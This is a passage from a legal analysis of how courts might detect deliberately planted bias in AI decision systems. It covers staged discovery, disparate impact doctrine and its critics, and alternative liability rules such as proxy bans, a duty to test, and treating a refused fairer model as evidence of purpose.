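A claimant usually can't examine the model before discovery begins. A judge could deal with this by ordering disclosure in stages. The claimant would first use outputs to make the claim plausible. The deployer would then let an expert examine the model and its earlier versions on the deployer's computers, which reduces the risk of a leak. The deployer would have to search its staff's messages only if the versions showed a jump it could not explain.

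Critics can fairly object that discovery itself puts pressure on defendants. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court worried that the cost of discovery pushes them to settle even weak claims. At least six of the 15 US actions that Chien and colleagues studied had settled by May 2025, including a federal agency's case against iTutor, whose recruiting software allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. These settlements don't show that the claims were weak, but cases often settle before a judge has ruled on the technical evidence. An unreliable interpretability method could therefore determine the outcome of a case without having to pass Rule 702.

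False alarms strengthen this objection. In Talaei and colleagues' experiments, an AI auditor repeatedly reported a preference for nuclear energy that nobody had planted. If a method flags 60% of deliberately biased models and 30% of honest ones, a flag only doubles the odds of deliberate bias, raising a 10% chance to about 18%. Judges should ask for both rates before they order a deployer to search its messages, and should give little weight to a finding that rests on feature labels alone.

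Staged disclosure also favours deployers that keep poor records. An investigator can compare versions of a model if the company has stored them all. If the company overwrites its models each week, the version that would have shown when the change happened may be gone before the duty to preserve evidence begins.

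## Should the law have to find intent at all?

A claimant usually needs a preserved model, its earlier versions and a revealing message to prove that someone planted a bias. Under a rule that ignores motive, the claimant needs none of these. US employment and housing law has long had such a rule, called disparate impact, and lawyers now disagree about whether to strengthen it, abolish it or replace it with something narrower.

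### Catching hidden intent without proving it

Disparate impact began with a case that looks a lot like masking. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither was significantly related to doing the work, and both kept out far more Black applicants than white ones. The trial judge found no intent to discriminate, but in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Congress had aimed Title VII at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". The company had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced the new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. Those details come from *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion hostile to such liability from the Office of Legal Counsel,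 the Justice Department office that advises the US government on the law. They suggest that *Griggs* stopped a practice that had a discriminatory purpose, though nobody had proved one.

"Smoking out" hidden intent in this way is still the least controversial justification for the doctrine, according to Kim and Eisler. They argue that it works better on algorithms, whose outputs a tester can reproduce, than on the human managers it was designed for. Even when a chatbot's answers vary, their average is stable. A claimant can also rerun a model without one input and measure whether the results are less discriminatory, which isn't possible with a manager's thinking. And a deployer that can't explain its model will struggle to justify using it.

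They think few such claims have succeeded because applicants lack information, not because the law is inadequate. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm screened them, and they see only their own result.

Kim and Eisler also call algorithms "flat", without the mood, habit and workplace culture that shape a manager's decision. That description fits a single model better than a product such as Workday's, whose disputed features came from two companies.

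A 2023 housing case shows how disparate impact doctrine can apply to a deliberate rule without anyone having to prove its purpose. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* describes how the property company Harbor Group used a chatbot that someone had configured to turn away people with government housing vouchers. Federal housing law doesn't protect voucher holders as such, so that law would have allowed even open hostility to them. But voucher holders are disproportionately Black, and a renter and a non-profit group sued on that basis. Harbor agreed in a settlement to stop turning voucher holders away, and the claimants never had to show that anyone at the company had race in mind.

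In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) go further and call the intent standard "unworkable, if not incoherent" for AI, because complex models don't yield explanations from which a person's intent could be inferred. That is true of models but less true of the people around them, as ICE's email about its detention tool showed. Their better argument is that a law that requires proof of intent will not reach the many gaps nobody intended, such as those a model learns from past segregation and unequal wealth. They want courts to build on the effects-based approach and examine outcomes more thoroughly than they do now.

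### The case against

If an employer gives every candidate the same test and one racial group does worse, the employer can keep the results and risk a disparate impact claim, or discard them because of the candidates' race and risk a claim of intentional discrimination. New Haven discarded its fire department exam results and lost in *Ricci*. Justice Scalia agreed with that outcome and added that disparate impact laws "place a racial thumb on the scales", because employers must look at the racial outcomes of their policies and act on them.

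The CFPB relies on this reasoning in its 2026 lending rule. It also quotes a federal judge's remark in *Louisiana v. EPA* (2024) that decision-makers are often "compelled to act intentionally" on a protected characteristic to avoid a disparate impact. The third authority is *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended race-conscious university admissions and held that the guarantee of equal protection is the same for every race. If the government may not itself favour a race, the argument runs, it may not pressure private firms into doing so by threatening them with lawsuits. Even if no regulator demands a quota, a cautious lender will estimate its applicants' race, compare the outcomes and keep adjusting its prices, marketing or cut-offs until the gap looks safe. On this view, anyone who loses a loan because of those adjustments has suffered the discrimination that civil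 rights law forbids.

Disparate impact also puts neutral rules under suspicion, because nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, often for reasons the employer did nothing to create. Dissenting in the 2015 housing case, Justice Thomas objected to treating an institution with a neutral practice as "guilty of discrimination until proved innocent". The CFPB worries that a lender that can't predict how a new model will affect every group may keep its old one, even if the new one would approve more people overall.

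This position grew much stronger in April 2026. Congress had amended the Voting Rights Act in 1982 so that claimants could rely on discriminatory results. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, the Supreme Court held that those results create liability only when the circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Six weeks later, the Office of Legal Counsel applied the same reasoning to employment. It concluded that an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid purpose, and that common requirements such as aptitude tests and background checks are presumed job-related. Courts need not follow the opinion, and the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that it doesn't change Title VII or end private and state claims.

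Opponents of the lending rule told the CFPB that it had given no example of a lender weighing race to avoid liability. That criticism is fair, since the CFPB presented the pressure to do so as a general fact about lenders. They also argued that credit, unlike university admission, is not a contest for a fixed number of places. This is less convincing, because a lender with limited money to lend has to ration it. An industry commenter said that lenders already have every incentive to lend to anyone creditworthy. Rouzer cites an estimate that financial institutions would earn $2 billion more in revenue a year if Black customers had the same access to their products as white customers. That suggests the incentive doesn't always work, although the estimate doesn't account for defaults.

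The constitutional argument is harder to answer. Kim and Eisler say that judges need not fear second-guessing human discretion when the decision-maker is a model, but they concede that fixing a model may require a redesign that takes account of race. Banks and colleagues warn that an employer who retrains a hiring model to narrow a racial gap could lose under the logic of *Ricci*. Timing may distinguish some cases from *Ricci*. New Haven threw out its results there after firefighters had studied for months and taken the exam, whereas a lender that picks the fairer of two models before anyone applies disappoints no one in that way. Some scholars also argue that adjusting a model doesn't classify any applicant by race. The Supreme Court has not ruled on either argument.

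### Three deployers under five rules

At least three narrower rules fall between requiring proof of intent and accepting disparate impact in full. The table compares all five rules using three hypothetical deployers whose models show gaps between groups. One planted its bias and hid it, one never looked for a gap, and one looked but found no other model that did the job as well. The table assumes that claimants can get the evidence each rule requires.

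| Rule | Hid a bias | Never looked | Had no better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of intent | Liable if its purpose comes out | Not liable | Not liable |
| Disparate impact | Liable unless it can justify the model and no better one exists | The same | Not liable if it can justify the model |
| Liability for an unjustified proxy | Liable if it used one | Liable if its model uses one | Depends on what counts as a justification |
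| Duty to test and keep the results | Liable if it skips or falsifies the tests | Liable | Not liable |
| Refusing a better model counts as evidence of purpose | At risk if it refused one | Not liable | Not liable |

Critics of disparate impact have most reason to worry about the deployer with no better option. In the invented lender's records, 4,500 of the 5,000 people in group A repaid and 4,000 of the 5,000 in group B. If the lender had a model that predicted repayment perfectly, it would approve 90% of group A and 80% of group B, a difference of about 14 standard deviations. The cheapest way to equalise the approval rates would be to refuse 500 people in group A who would have repaid. At $100 profit a loan, that would cost the lender $50,000 of its $850,000 profit.

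Banks and colleagues point out that when groups differ in the outcome being predicted, an accurate model will produce gaps that nobody can remove all at once. Equal approval rates, equal error rates and scores that mean the same for every group are usually incompatible, and disparate impact law offers little guidance on choosing between them. The lender with the perfect model should still win, because accuracy is a good justification and no alternative is as good. But it may have to prove that in court, and the cost could tempt it to quietly refuse those 500 people instead.

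### Liability for an unjustified proxy

A legislature could make it unlawful to rely on a proxy that adds nothing of its own to a prediction, whatever the deployer's motive. Fagan proposes a version of this rule, under which deployers would have to remove proxies whenever doing so doesn't reduce accuracy. Illinois has partly done this for employers. Kim and Eisler note that its law covers AI that "has the effect" of discriminating, and the same provision forbids using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group.

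This rule would catch the lender that planted the shopping habit, since the habit predicts nothing within either group. It would also catch a lender that let training software choose the habit and never checked. A deliberate discriminator could evade the rule by using a variable with some predictive value, such as an income requirement set far too high. The deployer with no better option is safe only if the law lets it keep a proxy whose removal would make the model noticeably worse.

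A proxy rule would miss the racial gap in loan approvals at Upstart, a lender that uses AI to decide on loans and interest rates. A borrowers' group alleged that Upstart's model would charge a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, almost $3,500 more on a five-year loan than a similar graduate of New York University. Upstart dropped the average admissions-test scores of applicants' colleges from the model and brought in the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the monitor found no proxies for race in the model. The model still approved Black applicants less often, and the monitor identified changes that would narrow the gap.

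### A duty to test

A duty to test would make it unlawful not to check a system for bias. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights argues that disparate impact already creates an informal duty, because the risk of a lawsuit gives deployers a reason to test before launch. Massachusetts faulted the student lender Earnest partly for not testing. In a 2024 complaint to the FTC about Aon's personality tests for job applicants, the American Civil Liberties Union similarly argued that the company's failure to assess the tests' harms was an unfair practice. The FTC has since stopped using its authority over unfair practices against discrimination.

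Kim and Eisler would require deployers to report outcomes by protected group, as US employers already do for their workforce. Regulators could audit the totals, but would have no access to source code or trade secrets. The totals would reveal gaps between groups, but not when managers learned of them or which models they rejected. For a later dispute about intent, deployers would also have to keep dated test results and a list of the alternatives they considered.

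A deployer that hid a bias would then have to produce evidence against itself or falsify it, and falsified results would be strong evidence that it knew. A deployer that never looked for bias could no longer benefit from ignorance. The records would be the best defence for a deployer with no better option, although a small employer might find the tests expensive and would need the software's supplier to run them.

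The penalty for not testing has to exceed what a deployer expects to lose by testing. If a lender thinks there is a 5% chance that an embarrassing test report will cost it $2 million, its expected loss is $100,000, and a $50,000 fine for not testing won't change its behaviour. A legislature could instead have courts presume that an untested gap is unjustified, so that liability for not testing would grow with the harm. It would also have to stop deployers from withholding the required results under attorney-client privilege, as Workday did with its own tests. And a duty to test would do little for applicants if the deployer's lawyers advised that *Ricci* made it legally risky to act on the results.

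### A refused alternative as evidence of purpose

Supporters and critics of disparate impact come closest to agreeing about a deployer that knows of a gap and rejects an equally good model with a smaller gap. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that this refusal can support a strong inference of pretext. It reasons that if the alternative has no downside, the employer more likely chose its practice at least partly because of the effects, which is the test in *Feeney*. Title VII already makes an employer liable if it "refuses to adopt" such an alternative, whereas the opinion treats the refusal as evidence of motive.

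This is the only one of the three narrower rules that bears directly on purpose, and it is the most lenient toward a deployer that had no better option, because that deployer has refused nothing. One weakness is that a deployer that never searches never refuses anything, so the rule alone gives deployers a reason not to look. In a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court treated a company that deliberately avoided learning a fact as though it had known it, but under *Feeney* even knowledge of a gap is not enough to prove purpose. Combining the rule with a duty to test would remove most of this problem. A regulator or claimant with access to the data could also build the better model, send it to the deployer and record the answer.

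The other weakness is that people will disagree about whether an alternative model is equally good. Upstart refused its monitor's changes because they made its predictions less accurate. The monitor called the loss "so small as to not be meaningful" and expected a court to agree that the altered model would serve the business equally well. On the Office of Legal Counsel's view, an alternative must match the original in cost and every other burden, so a measurable loss would probably defeat the inference. A deployer that wanted the gap could nearly always find such a loss. Courts would do better to set a margin, perhaps the ordinary variation in accuracy between two training runs of the same model, and to treat a refusal as suspicious when the loss falls within it.

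### What the law loses without intent

None of these proposals would abolish claims of intentional discrimination. But if an easier claim is always available, as it was in the disputes over Earnest and Workday, investigators may stop looking for evidence of intent.

One drawback of not looking for intent is that victims can recover less money. Under Title VII, a worker who proves intentional discrimination can ask a jury for compensatory and punitive damages, with a combined limit of $50,000 to $300,000 depending on the employer's size. A worker who proves only disparate impact can get back pay and a court order, but has no right to a jury. The Reconstruction-era statute on contracts has no such limit and covers loans as well as jobs, but it requires proof of intentional race discrimination. So a deployer that deliberately introduced a bias, but is found liable only for disparate impact,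 pays about as much as a careless one would.

Constitutional claims would not change, because only the courts or an amendment could remove the purpose requirement in *Washington v. Davis*. This matters most when a public agency uses the model. Someone denied a benefit by a state agency can't sue over racial effects under Title VI, so a race claim will often depend on proving purpose. If investigators, experts and lawyers have had little practice proving it elsewhere, that person is worse off.

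The law would also lose a way of assigning blame. Rejected applicants would learn from a finding of disparate impact that the model was unjustified, but not that someone set out to exclude people like them, and the analyst who planted the bias could move to another firm with a clean record. Distinguishing deliberate from accidental bias also protects honest deployers. Justice Thomas's complaint about being presumed guilty is strongest where the public hears "discrimination" and assumes malice. A lender that carelessly chose the wrong target can better answer that assumption if courts still rule separately, and only on evidence, that some lenders discriminated on purpose.
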